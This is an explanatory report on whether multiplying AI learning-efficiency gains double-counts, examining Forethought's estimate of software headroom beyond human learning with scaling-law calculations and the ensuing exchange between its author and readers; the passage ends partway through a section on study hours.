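# Do AI learning-efficiency gains multiply? Double-counting and interaction in estimates of software headroom

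## What an efficiency multiplier is and when multipliers multiply

AI systems get better for two broad reasons. Developers use more computation to train them, and they find ways to get more out of each unit of computation. The second is called software progress and includes better algorithms, better training data and better ways of using a trained model. Some forecasters expect software progress to speed up sharply when AI can do AI research. Forethought, a research organisation, uses the term ASARA for AI that can fully automate AI research and development. It uses "software intelligence explosion" for the rapid progress that might follow, in which better AI writes better AI software even if the stock of computer chips never grows.

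Software efficiency can't improve forever, since no program could produce expert-level thought on a pocket calculator. The headroom is the total improvement still possible before reaching effective limits. Nobody can measure it directly. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimated part of it by asking how much more efficiently AI could learn than a human brain does. The paper listed separate gains, guessed a factor for each, and multiplied them, which gave a range from ten thousand to a hundred trillion. It also lowered the top of the range because of the risk of double counting. Whether products like this are too high depends on what the factors measure and when it is valid to multiply them.

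### The units

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its training took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP (own calculation: 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, using an approximation explained below).

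An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten. A gain of 1,000X is 3 OOMs, and a gain of 3X is about half an OOM. Multiplying factors is the same as adding their OOMs, so people who handle very large factors prefer to work with their logarithms, or in "log space". For example, Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) adds about 12 OOMs from software (a factor of a trillion) to about 6 from better chips (a factor of a million), for a total of about 18.

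An efficiency multiplier is the factor by which one improvement cuts the compute needed for a given result. If a training run needed 10²⁴ FLOP before the improvement and needs 2 × 10²³ after it, the multiplier is 5. This is usually measured as the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that first compares performance with and without the improvement, using the same amount of training compute. The gain is the estimated compute the old method would need to reach the better performance, divided by the compute actually used. In the paper's toy example, the gain is 5.

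Estimating an efficiency multiplier requires a fair comparison with the old method. When Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to reason step by step), the largest model in their comparison had been trained on too little data for its size. This made extra compute look less effective than it should have, which inflated the apparent gain from prompting.

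Effective compute is physical training compute times the efficiency of the software that uses it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of GPT-2 and GPT-4, two OpenAI language models about four years apart. Between them, physical training compute grew roughly 10,000X, and algorithms improved by about 3X a year, or 80X over the period. Effective compute therefore grew about 800,000X, or 5.9 orders of magnitude (OOMs), with 4 from physical compute and 1.9 from algorithms.

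### Upward and downward gains

A developer can use a 10X efficiency improvement in two ways. It can train a model as good as the old one with a tenth of the compute, which is a downward gain. Or it can use the same compute to train a better model, as good as the old method would have produced with ten times the compute, which is an upward gain. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, is an example of a downward gain. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* reports that it matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the compute that comparable models used.

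An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute, explains the link with a graph of capability against training compute (on a logarithmic scale). The old method gives a rising line, and the improvement shifts that line to the left. The horizontal distance between the two lines is the multiplier. If the lines are parallel, the multiplier is the same at every level of capability.

If the two methods' scaling curves are not parallel, the efficiency multiplier depends on where it is measured. Suppose a new method needs 10²³ FLOP to match what the old one did with 10²⁴, and with 10²⁴ FLOP it matches what the old one would do with 10²⁶. For a developer with a budget of 10²⁴ FLOP, the gain is 10X measured downward, by the compute saved in matching the old result, and 100X measured upward, by the extra compute the old method would need to match the new result. Davidson and colleagues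 point out this ambiguity in their own measure. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) deal with it by treating the gain as a function of compute, so a single multiplier is only that function's value at one chosen scale.

Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, shows how far apart the two readings can get. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, BERT, for 3% of the teacher's training compute. That is a downward gain of more than thirty. But a lab whose best model took 10²⁵ FLOP cannot distil its way to a better model for the same 10²⁵, so at the frontier the upward gain is roughly nothing. (The 3% also leaves out the compute that went into the teacher.)

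Forethought estimates upward headroom. It thinks downward headroom could be much smaller, because nobody could train a human-level system with the compute GPT-4 uses in a single forward pass, which produces one token. This difference makes the evidence harder to use, because Gundlach and colleagues, for instance, measured the compute needed to reach a fixed score. Such results apply to a very large upward total only if the lines stay parallel that far, and nobody has plotted them that far.

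### The condition for multiplying

Suppose improvement A makes training 2X more efficient and improvement B makes it 3X more efficient. The conventional assumption, as Gundlach and colleagues describe it, is that the two together make it 6X more efficient. The reasoning is that A halves the compute needed for training, and B cuts the remaining compute to a third.

It works only if B cuts the bill to a third regardless of whether A got there first. In general, each gain must be the same size whether or not the others are present. Write m(A) for the multiplier of A alone, and m(B given A) for the multiplier of B once A is in place. Then

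combined gain = m(A) × m(B given A)

and this is always true, because it is only bookkeeping. The assumption comes in when someone replaces m(B given A) with m(B), the multiplier that B has by itself.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the software gain, so the gain needs to be the same size at every scale of physical compute. Some gains are not. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports experiments on small language models in which one group of improvements held up across the scales tested, with a combined gain of up to 3.5X. Another group made the smallest models worse and matched the baseline only as the models grew. Gains can also shrink with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites work in which filtering the training data helped at low compute but helped less as compute rose, until the best policy was no filtering. The 800,000X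 figure for growth in effective compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4 is therefore partly a convention, because it depends on the scale at which the software gain is measured.

### Overlap, interaction and shared uncertainty

Multiplying gains together can go wrong in three ways, and people tend to call all of them double counting. For example, a list might have two gains, each estimated at 10X, for a product of 100X.

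Overlap, or double-counting in the strict sense, is counting one gain under two headings. Suppose the entries are "better textbooks" and "less time on irrelevant material". Textbooks get better partly by leaving out irrelevant material. If that omission accounts for half an OOM under each heading, the list includes the same half an OOM twice, and the true total is 1.5 OOMs, or about 32X. If the headings are two names for the same thing, the total is 10X. Overlap always makes the total too high. Defining the headings more carefully fixes this and requires no experiment. Even sensible-looking categories can easily overlap. Davidson and colleagues note that theirs often do, since programs that organise a model's work on a task commonly also generate several candidate answers, and generating and choosing between candidates is a separate category.

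Even distinct gains can interact, meaning that the size of one depends on which others are already in place. A student with a perfect memory, for example, may get less out of a better textbook. An improvement may also be useless until something else is in place. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of Adam, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Adam makes training more efficient for transformers, the design behind current language models, but most of the best LSTMs, an earlier design, were trained without it.

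When improvements interact, the product of their gains depends on where in the sequence of improvements each gain was measured. In the toy table below, "measured first" means adding only one improvement to the old system, where each is worth 10X. "Measured last" means removing only one improvement from the finished system, which researchers call an ablation.

| How the two gains relate | True combined gain | Product if each is measured first | Product if each is measured last |
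|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100X | 10 × 10 = 100X | 10 × 10 = 100X |
| Each weakens the other | 30X | 10 × 10 = 100X | 3 × 3 = 9X |
| Each strengthens the other | 300X | 10 × 10 = 100X | 30 × 30 = 900X |

Adding two improvements in a different order produces the same finished system but changes how much of the gain is credited to each. Suppose the improvements weaken each other, so that each gives 10X if added first but only 3X if added second. The total gain is 10 × 3 = 30X, not 10 × 10 = 100X or 3 × 3 = 9X.

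Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations and found that the combined gain was sub-multiplicative, or smaller than the product of the separate gains. They explain this by analogy with cars. A Model T engine may run worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T because the parts around it don't fit, so the swap exaggerates how much of the progress came from engines. This is the case in the bottom row of the table, where the parts strengthen each other and the product is too high because each part's gain was measured with the others already in place. So a product that is too high does not prove that the gains weaken each other.

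A forecaster who lists possible gains over the human brain usually imagines one change at a time to an otherwise ordinary brain. When gains are measured this way, multiplying two of them overestimates their combined effect only if they weaken each other. Davidson and colleagues suspect that gains serving the same task often do, leaving the combined gain far below the product, but they found too few studies that report both the separate and the combined figures to check.

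Estimates share uncertainty when their errors tend to go the same way, perhaps because they rest on the same guess about the brain or because one optimistic person made all of them. If the ranges are symmetric in log space, shared uncertainty makes very low and very high totals more likely without moving the median. Suppose each of the two gains could be 2X, 10X or 50X, with equal chances, which is a symmetric range in log space. If the errors are unrelated, the total has a one-in-nine chance of being 4X and a one-in-nine chance of being 2,500X. If the errors always match, each of those chances is one in three. The median is 100X in both cases.

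A single input can change the total greatly. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a total efficiency gain of 3,360X by 2023, but varying the difference between two fitted exponents by 25% in each direction gave totals from 485X to 35,860X. If estimates of two gains both depended on such an input, they would rise and fall together. That shared dependence calls for a wider range, not a lower estimate; the reverse is true of overlap.

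### A scaling law

Some of the gains on Forethought's list concern how much data a learner gets for its size, and for those there is a formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained several hundred language models of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted this scaling law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite data. The exponents α and β set how fast these penalties shrink as N and D grow. The original fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. *Chinchilla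 Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the law to data recovered from the original work and rejected those constants, but not the law's form.

Training compute is approximated as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) explains that training takes about 6N FLOP per token, compared with 2N for inference. The extra compute is used to adjust the parameters.

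With a fixed compute budget, a bigger model means less data. The compute-optimal split between the two gives the lowest loss. At that split, making the model 1% bigger would reduce the loss exactly as much as adding 1% more data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best ratio of data to parameters hardly changes with the budget if α and β are close. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb, and a model with too little data for its size by this standard is undertrained. Developers often go far above 20 on purpose because a small model trained on a lot of data is cheap to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget.

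The terms in the loss formula are added, which matters for anyone who wants to multiply efficiency gains. Under the original constants, Chinchilla's loss is about 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 (own calculation from the N and D given earlier). A model ten times larger, trained on the same data, would reduce the 0.08 to 0.04 and leave the 0.16 unchanged, removing less than a fifth of the avoidable loss. With unlimited data, the third term would vanish, and the same increase in size would remove more than half of the avoidable loss. The benefit of a larger model therefore depends on the amount of data, and the formula lets us calculate this interaction.

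It is unclear how far to trust this calculation. The 2022 law is intended for choosing a ratio of data to parameters, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found it poor at predicting the loss of training runs much larger than those used to fit it, with errors that grew with the gap in compute. The law's additive form is also in some doubt. *Skaling* (2026) tested a law that couples model size and data instead of only adding their effects, and on one large set of runs the coupled version had about a third of the error when extrapolating to bigger models. Size and data therefore probably interact somewhat differently from the way the 2022 formula implies.

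## The Forethought estimate: seven gains over human learning

Tom Davidson, first author of the 2023 paper on improving models without retraining, wrote Forethought's August 2025 estimate with Tom Houlden. They needed a number for the headroom because their simulation of a software intelligence explosion has a ceiling, and a higher ceiling leaves room for a longer explosion. As software gets closer to the ceiling, the same research effort achieves less, and at the ceiling it achieves nothing.

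The Forethought estimate covers only training efficiency and splits the distance from ASARA to the best possible learning into two gaps. The first, between ASARA and human learning, is one number divided by another. The second, between human learning and the best possible learning, is the product of seven guesses, so double-counting is a concern there.

### From ASARA to the human brain

Davidson and Houlden assumed that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and that a person learns for 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds. A lifetime of human learning then takes 10²⁴ FLOP. For ASARA they assumed a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the biggest lab could manage by the end of the decade. They also assumed that a trained ASARA does as much AI research per FLOP as a human expert. On these assumptions, ASARA needs 10,000 times as much compute as a person to get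 equally good, so it is 4 OOMs less efficient at learning.

Forethought called this a "very toy calculation". Both the brain's compute and ASARA's training compute are very uncertain, so Forethought widened its estimate of the gap to 2–6 orders of magnitude.

The assumption about research per FLOP fits their definition of ASARA, which replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies thinking 30 times as fast, giving 900 times as much labour. A lab running ASARA on 10²¹ FLOP per second would have the compute of a million brains. If the lab had 1,000 human researchers, that would be 1,000 brains per researcher, which is close to the 900 in the definition.

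This first gap compares the compute two learners need to reach the same expert level, so it is a downward gain, while the gains beyond the brain are upward. Adding the two is safe only if the scaling lines are parallel.

### The seven gains

Davidson and Houlden listed seven ways to improve on human learning. Three improve the data that a brain learns from, and four improve the brain's algorithm.

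| Gain over human learning | Factor | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| More data | 10–100,000X | 1–5 |
| More of the data relevant | 3–10X | 0.5–1 |
| Better data quality | 3–300X | 0.5–2.5 |
| No biological constraints | 3–100X | 0.5–2 |
| Going beyond human variation | 3–10X | 0.5–1 |
| Better learning algorithm | 3–30X | 0.5–1.5 |
| Better coordination | 3–10X | 0.5–1 |
| **All seven** | **about 7,000X to 90 trillion X** | **4–14** |

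The OOM column counts 3X as half an OOM, which is slightly generous. The low ends add up to 4 OOMs (1 plus six halves), and the high ends add up to 14 (5 + 1 + 2.5 + 2 + 1 + 1.5 + 1). The factors in the last row are this report's own calculation, from multiplying the seven low ends together and the seven high ends together.

"More data" has by far the widest range. It rests on the idea that the brain is undertrained. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in only about 10⁹ data points in 30 years, at one per second. Under the Chinchilla rule, it would need 20 data points per synapse.

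The relevance gain reflects how people spend their time. An expert in machine learning does at most eight hours of focused learning a day, while an AI system could do 24, which alone gives 3X. The rest of the range comes from the fact that much of what the expert learned in those eight hours was poetry or history. The data quality gain covers only the relevant hours. People learn much faster from an outstanding teacher who has worked hard on the material, and AI could prepare even better material, including demonstrations of superhuman work. Limiting quality to relevant material sensibly separates these two gains, but Davidson and Houlden don't draw such a line anywhere else on the list.

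The first algorithm gain comes from dropping biological constraints. Signals in the brain travel slowly across a three-dimensional organ. The brain also can't use weight sharing, the reuse of the same connection strengths in different places, which is essential to transformers. Each synapse adjusts itself using only nearby activity, whereas the usual way of training AI adjusts every parameter according to its effect on the final output. But Davidson and Houlden point out that AI hardware has its own constraints, such as how fast it can access memory. And evolution shaped the brain's hardware and software together, which a software-only explosion can't do. They estimate the gain at "maybe" 3–100X.

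The gain from human variation has a more explicit basis. People differ a lot in cognitive ability, and combining the best mutations might raise intelligence by more than 100 IQ points. A rough calculation behind the paper equates doubling the compute in a lifetime of learning with about 30 IQ points, so 100 points would be worth 10X. By the same conversion, the low end of the 3–10X range is worth about 48 points (own calculation). The range is a bit cautious, since its high end corresponds to a gain of only 100 points.

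A learning algorithm better than the brain's is possible because evolution searches blindly and can produce inefficient designs. One of the giraffe's nerves, for example, runs down the neck and back up again, ending close to where it started. The brain's learning algorithm also has to fit in the genome, which holds at most about 10⁹ bits. AI could write a far more complicated algorithm, or even code knowledge in directly.

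The coordination gain comes from how copies of an AI could pass each other their internal states directly, while people have to coordinate through language. Davidson and Houlden expect this to make large teams more capable. That is surely valuable, but it doesn't obviously improve how much one learner gets out of its training compute, which is what the other six gains are supposed to measure.

The data gains make up 8.5 of the 14 OOMs at the high end and 2 of the 4 at the low end (own calculation from the table). "More data" alone accounts for 5 of the 14, so the top of the range depends heavily on whether a scaling law for language models applies to brains.

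The estimate also assumes that its two halves are compatible, so that AI can copy whatever the brain does better and keep its own advantages. Today's language models already share weights, use a non-local learning rule and train around the clock. If ASARA has these advantages and still needs 10,000X the brain's compute, the brain must be doing something else better by more than 10,000X. AI may be able to combine the two, but the brain's way of learning developed under the brain's constraints, and nobody knows how much of its efficiency would survive without them.

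### Cutting 14 to 10

Davidson and Houlden lowered the high end from 14 OOMs to 10, writing that it "seems extremely high" and that there was "some risk of double counting some of the gains". They left the low end at 4. Adding the 2–6 OOMs between ASARA and the brain gives a total headroom of 6–16 OOMs. Effective compute for training has recently grown by about 10X a year, so they equate this with 6–16 years of AI progress at recent rates. Their simulation draws uniformly from that range, with a median of 11.

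A cut of 4 OOMs is a factor of 10,000. Forethought applied it to the total without changing any of the seven ranges, and didn't say which gains overlap or by how much. To remove 4 OOMs from the high end through overlap alone, one would have to delete several entries outright, such as those for biological constraints, human variation and coordination (2 + 1 + 1, own calculation). That would mean three of the four algorithm gains add nothing to the rest of the list.

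Overlap should also lower the bottom of the range. If two headings cover the same gain, the low total counts it twice as well, and merging two of the 3X entries would reduce the 4 to 3.5. One could defend leaving the bottom alone because the low ends are already cautious, but correcting only the top looks more like a judgement that 14 is implausible than an attempt to find and remove the overlap.

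The history of the number also supports this. The paper first gave the sum of the high ends as 12 OOMs and cut it by 2, to 10. A reader commenting online added up the seven items and got 14, and noted that even 14 might be low, because the paper describes the relevance gain as "at least" 3–10X and the sum assumes that it stops at 10X. Davidson agreed that the sum was wrong and changed the 12 to 14, but he left the reduced figure at 10.

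So the cut grew from 100X to 10,000X, with the same explanation. If the 10 had come from an estimate of how much the items overlap, it would have risen with the sum. Davidson did rerun the simulation with 16 instead of 10, which made the most extreme outcomes somewhat more likely. The 16 seemed too high to him, but he thought it was a reasonable choice for someone else to make.

### Is 14 OOMs too many?

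The same reader wasn't convinced that 14 was extreme, since the estimate concerns the limits of arbitrarily powerful technology and there isn't much to compare that with. Technologies have made very large gains before. The reader estimated that the cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005, but admitted to picking a favourable example.

Davidson liked the example but answered that transistors started out much worse than anything evolution had produced, and he thought the brain was still more energy-efficient than the best chips. Gains over a bad early technology don't tell us much about how far a good one can be improved, so he directly estimated how far the brain's efficiency could be exceeded. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 watts, the brain gets about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. The relevant ceiling is Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information.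 Forethought's earlier note on physical limits puts this ceiling at 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule and allows about ten erasures per FLOP, which gives 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. That is about 6 OOMs above the brain.

Davidson remarked that 6 OOMs is less than 14, but still about half as much in log space. That is generous, since the two differ by a factor of a hundred million. The comparison does make it harder to dismiss a gain of several OOMs over the brain as absurd. But it can't be used to estimate how many OOMs are available in learning, because the compute needed to learn something, unlike energy per operation, has no known physical floor.

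Davidson and Houlden gave another reason for doubt, which was that gains this size would be much bigger than anything seen so far in training efficiency. Epoch AI had found an improvement of two orders of magnitude in three years for GPT-2 and no examples of much bigger gains. The reader asked whether that was a downward gain, since it measured how much less compute developers needed to reproduce an old model. Davidson said he hadn't appreciated this and conceded that it weakened the case against a large upper bound. He knew of no data on upward gains, but he suggested a way to get some. Someone could train the best model possible today on GPT-2's compute budget, then extrapolate the old scaling curves to see how much compute the old methods would have needed to match it.

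### Where the ranges came from

Another reader raised a more basic objection, asking why a better learning algorithm should be worth 3–30X rather than 300X or 3 million, and why data quality should stop at 300X. The known laws of physics barely constrain either number, and the reader found nothing in the paper that ruled out much larger ones. The reader also worried that a long paper with growth equations and thousands of simulated outcomes could make people think the forecast had much more evidence behind it than it did.

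Davidson defended the model, which is only four lines of code, but conceded much of the criticism of its inputs. He had interviewed people about how learning could become more efficient than the brain's, asked them to guess the size of each gain, and then had others review the results. He called the learning-algorithm item "and all other possible improvements" and agreed that it was especially ungrounded. He had included it because a reviewer had said there could be further fundamental improvements, and omitting them would have biased the total downward. He accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than his range, as another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, had similarly argued, and thought he had probably understated that uncertainty. He guessed that a week of research and expert interviews could improve the numbers substantially.

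He maintained that the paper contained some evidence about the limits. For some items, such as the undertrained brain, the irrelevant data and the variation between people, a reader can see roughly where the number comes from and argue with it. The others are guesses. He called them "particularly untrustworthy" but thought they were still somewhat informative. The interviews turned up several potentially large improvements over the brain, when they might have turned up no important ones.

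This reply is decent evidence that AI can learn more efficiently than the brain, but much weaker evidence about how much more efficiently. If knowledgeable people can each think of a way to beat the brain, the headroom is probably more than zero OOMs. But little constrains their guesses about whether a given item is worth 3X or 3,000X.

The method can also lead to double-counting, because people may describe the same improvement in different words, and sorting their answers under headings afterwards won't necessarily remove the overlap. A catch-all item for other improvements avoids double-counting only if the people guessing its size left out everything already on the list. Guesses collected in one round of interviews may also share errors.

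The two complaints about the estimate can both be right. The items may overlap, which would make their product too high, and some of the individual items may be too low. After the exchange, Forethought added a sentence to the paper conceding that some factors, such as biological constraints and fundamental improvements, could plausibly exceed their upper estimates. In the same passage, Forethought lowers the total to account for double-counting. The figures themselves had not changed as of October 2026.

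### The 12 OOMs in the March note

The figure of about 12 OOMs of software headroom comes from Forethought's March 2025 note, which uses the same two steps with a different starting point. Forethought assumed that GPT-6, then unreleased, would be as big a step up from GPT-4 as GPT-4 was from GPT-2, and would therefore take 10²⁹ FLOP to train. If each of those FLOP were as useful as a FLOP in the brain, GPT-6's training would be 5 OOMs less efficient than human learning. Adding 4–10 OOMs to these 5 for gains beyond the brain gives 9–15, with a midpoint of 12.

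The 4–10 range is Davidson and Houlden's own, which the note cites several months before the August publication date, so the 12 is not an independent check on the August total of 6–16 (midpoint 11). The extra OOM comes entirely from assuming a larger training run. The March range is narrower only because the note treats the gap to the brain as a fixed 5 OOMs. Without the cut for double-counting, the gains beyond the brain would range from 4 to 14 OOMs, and the same method would give a midpoint of 14 (own calculation: 5 + 9). This unexplained cut lowers the headline number by a factor of 100.

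Gains could fail to multiply even if none of them overlap. A reader responding to the March note argued that children spend at least a tenth of their first decade building a basic model of the world, and that evolution has already optimised much of this early learning, so better schooling would do little to shorten it. If one year out of thirty can't be shortened at all, improving the other twenty-nine can't cut the total by more than 30X (own calculation). By comparison, the relevance and quality gains on Forethought's list multiply to 3,000X at their high ends.

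Forethought replied that this objection seemed to allow learning after age five or six to become orders of magnitude more efficient, and that it didn't address the argument about the undertrained brain. Also, the 30X cap limits the downward gain. The upward gain might be larger, because a learner that kept its full thirty years' worth of compute could use the time it saved to learn more.

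## Model size, training time and data quality in one scaling law

"More data" is the only one of Forethought's seven gains that is calculated from a formula. The calculation applies the 2022 scaling law to the brain, treating it as a very large language model trained on very little data. Because that law covers both model size and data, it can also show how a gain from more data combines with a gain from better data.

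### Rebuilding the undertrained brain

If we treat the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses as parameters and each of the 10⁹ seconds in about 30 years as a data point, the usual approximation of 6 FLOP per parameter per data point gives a training compute of 6 × 10¹⁴ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²³ FLOP. That is close to the 10²⁴ FLOP that Forethought assumes for a lifetime of human learning, so the analogy at least gets the brain's total compute about right.

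With the constants from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the brain's penalty for finite size is 406.4 / (10¹⁴)^0.34, or about 0.007. Its penalty for finite data is 410.7 / (10⁹)^0.28, or about 1.240. The avoidable loss is therefore 1.247, and more than 99% of it comes from the shortage of data.

The next step is to find the training run that reaches the same avoidable loss with the least compute. At the compute-optimal split, 1% more size lowers the loss as much as 1% more data, so α times the size penalty equals β times the data penalty. For a total of 1.247, the size penalty is 0.563 and the data penalty is 0.684. Solving the size penalty for N and the data penalty for D gives the middle column below (own calculation from the constants above).

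| | Brain as it is | Cheapest run with the same loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10¹⁴ | 2.55 × 10⁸ | 390,000X fewer |
| Data points | 10⁹ | 8.4 × 10⁹ | 8.4X more |
| Training compute | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 47,000X less |

The gain of 4.7 OOMs comes entirely from using a smaller model, which cuts training compute by 5.6 OOMs, while the extra data adds back 0.9. Forethought argues that evolution didn't produce smaller brains that learn from more data because animals don't live long enough. At one data point a second, training even the small model would take about 265 years. Giving each of the brain's synapses 20 data points, as the Chinchilla rule requires, would take about 63 million years.

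A bigger model and longer training can't both count as gains at fixed compute, because compute is proportional to size times data. A learner that gets 10X bigger can train on only a tenth as much data. The available gain comes from moving to the right ratio of size to data, which a learner can do only once. The brain is already far too big for its data by this standard, so making it bigger on the same compute would make it worse.

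Forethought first read the gain off a chart and got more than 5 OOMs. Tamay Besiroglu, the first author of *Chinchilla Scaling*, then wrote code to calculate it and got 4.5. Rounding probably explains the difference from 4.7. *Chinchilla Scaling* gives the 2022 exponents to four decimal places, and the gain is 4.54 OOMs when calculated with them.

Other published fits give similar answers. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the law separately to C4, a collection of web text. *Skaling* fitted both the additive law and its own coupled law to two large sets of training runs. The coupled law raises the sum of the two penalties to a power. That power does not affect the comparison here, because two learners have the same loss only if their sums are equal. I calculated the gains below from the published constants.

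| Fit | A, α | B, β | Gain (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 law, rounded | 406.4, 0.34 | 410.7, 0.28 | 4.7 |
| 2022 law, unrounded exponents | 406.4, 0.3392 | 410.7, 0.2849 | 4.5 |
| *Chinchilla Scaling*, corrected refit | 482.0, 0.3478 | 2,085, 0.3658 | 4.7 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 521, 0.353 | 1,488, 0.353 | 4.6 |
| *Skaling*, additive, Farseer runs | 48, 0.27 | 110, 0.24 | 5.0 |
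| *Skaling*, additive, own runs | 500, 0.34 | 710, 0.31 | 4.4 |
| *Skaling*, coupled, Farseer runs | 290, 0.32 | 6,000, 0.39 | 5.5 |
| *Skaling*, coupled, own runs | 5.3 million, 0.73 | 7.1 million, 0.63 | 5.5 |

If the brain is a Chinchilla-style learner with these inputs, the gain is about 4.4–5.5 orders of magnitude, near the top of Forethought's range of 1–5. This estimate depends much less on the choice of constants than on whether the inputs make sense.

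These are downward gains, while Forethought's headroom is upward. An upward version would use the brain's whole 6 × 10²³ FLOP at the best ratio of parameters to data, with about 33 billion parameters and 3 trillion data points. This would cut the avoidable loss from 1.247 to 0.239 (own calculation, 2022 constants). No number of synapses could match that with 10⁹ data points, because the data penalty alone is 1.240. The upward gain is therefore infinite in the strict sense, so it is not a very useful measure.

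A more convenient measure is the compute that an optimal run on ordinary data would need to match each learner. This is 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the brain as it is and 6 × 10²³ FLOP for the rebalanced learner, so the gain is again 4.7 OOMs.

### When better data multiplies exactly

Suppose that better data makes each data point worth q ordinary ones, so that a model trained on D of them does as well as it would have done on qD ordinary ones. Call this useful amount U = qD. The training run still processes only D data points, so its compute is

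C = 6ND = 6NU / q

and therefore 6NU = qC. A developer with the better data and a budget of C has to choose N and U so that their product stays within the limit. A developer with ordinary data and a budget of qC has exactly the same choice to make. They reach the same best loss, so the better data is worth a factor of exactly q in compute.

This holds at every budget, so the old and new scaling lines are parallel and the upward and downward gains are equal. The result doesn't depend on the constants or on the additive form. It also holds for the coupled law in *Skaling* and for any other law in which loss depends on model size and the useful amount of data.

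This holds only if q is the same for all model and dataset sizes, the better data costs no more per data point, and the developer chooses the model size and the amount of data again once the better data is available. With q = 100 and the brain's compute, for example, the best model has 8X more parameters and trains on 8X fewer data points (own calculation: 100^0.45, where 0.45 is β / (α + β)).

Better data should therefore lower the best ratio of data to parameters. *Chinchilla Scaling* reports that researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found this in their own models. Their finding agrees with the prediction only in direction, but it is what one would expect if quality works roughly like extra quantity.

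Gains from more data and better data can multiply without double-counting, even though both concern data. If rebalancing gives 4.7 OOMs and each data point then becomes 100X as valuable (2.0 OOMs), the total is 4.7 + 2.0 = 6.7 OOMs.

### How the order changes the credit

The total gain is 6.7 OOMs whichever improvement comes first, but the share attributed to each depends on the order. The table shows how much compute an optimal run on ordinary data would need to match each of four learners (own calculation, 2022 constants, q = 100).

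| Learner | Compute of the matching run | Gain over the brain (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| Brain as it is | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0 |
| Brain with better data | 5.2 × 10²² FLOP | 3.6 |
| Rebalanced learner with ordinary data | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 4.7 |
| Rebalanced learner with better data | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.7 |

Rebalancing first gives 4.7 OOMs, and the better data then adds 2.0. If the better data comes first, it gives 3.6, and rebalancing then adds 3.1. The total is 6.7 either way. Estimating each gain on an otherwise ordinary brain and adding the results would give 8.3, which is too high by a factor of 40.

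A hundredfold improvement in data is worth more than 100X to the ordinary brain because the brain is so short of data that nearly all its avoidable loss is in the data term. For a q-fold improvement, the rating rises roughly as q^(1 + β/α), or q^1.82. But much of that gain comes from making the brain less undertrained, which rebalancing would have done anyway. The corrected constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* make the effect slightly stronger. Better data is worth 4.0 OOMs if it comes first, and rebalancing then adds 2.7. Adding together the gains each would give if it came first overstates the total by 2.0 OOMs.

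The order effect disappears if one holds the result fixed and counts the compute saved. With better data, the brain could reach its old loss on 10⁷ data points instead of 10⁹, saving 2.0 OOMs. Rebalancing would then save 4.7 OOMs, the same as before. The order effect appears only when one asks how much better a learner becomes on the same compute. This is the upward question, which Forethought wants to answer.

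Forethought's product may be too high for this reason, depending on what its factor of 3–300X for data quality measures. If the factor means that an hour with superb material is worth up to 300 ordinary hours, it is q and multiplying is fine. If it instead describes how much more capable a person would be after 30 years of superb teaching, converted into compute, it is the gain for an undertrained brain, and multiplying it by the rebalancing gain is wrong.

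The two readings can give quite different totals. The high ends for relevance and quality add up to 3.5 OOMs. If these describe the value of better data to an undertrained brain, the corresponding q is only about 1.9 OOMs, and the three data gains total 6.6 OOMs instead of 8.2 (own calculation, with 4.7 for rebalancing). Forethought writes about people learning more efficiently when someone presents the material well, which better fits the reading that gives 8.2. But it also treats all its gains as upward ones, which fits the reading that gives 6.6, and it says this part of its estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork.

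### Relevant data and extra study hours

Forethought's estimated gain for relevant data comes partly from an AI studying twenty-four hours a day instead of eight. On one reading, this extra study time is "more data" again.

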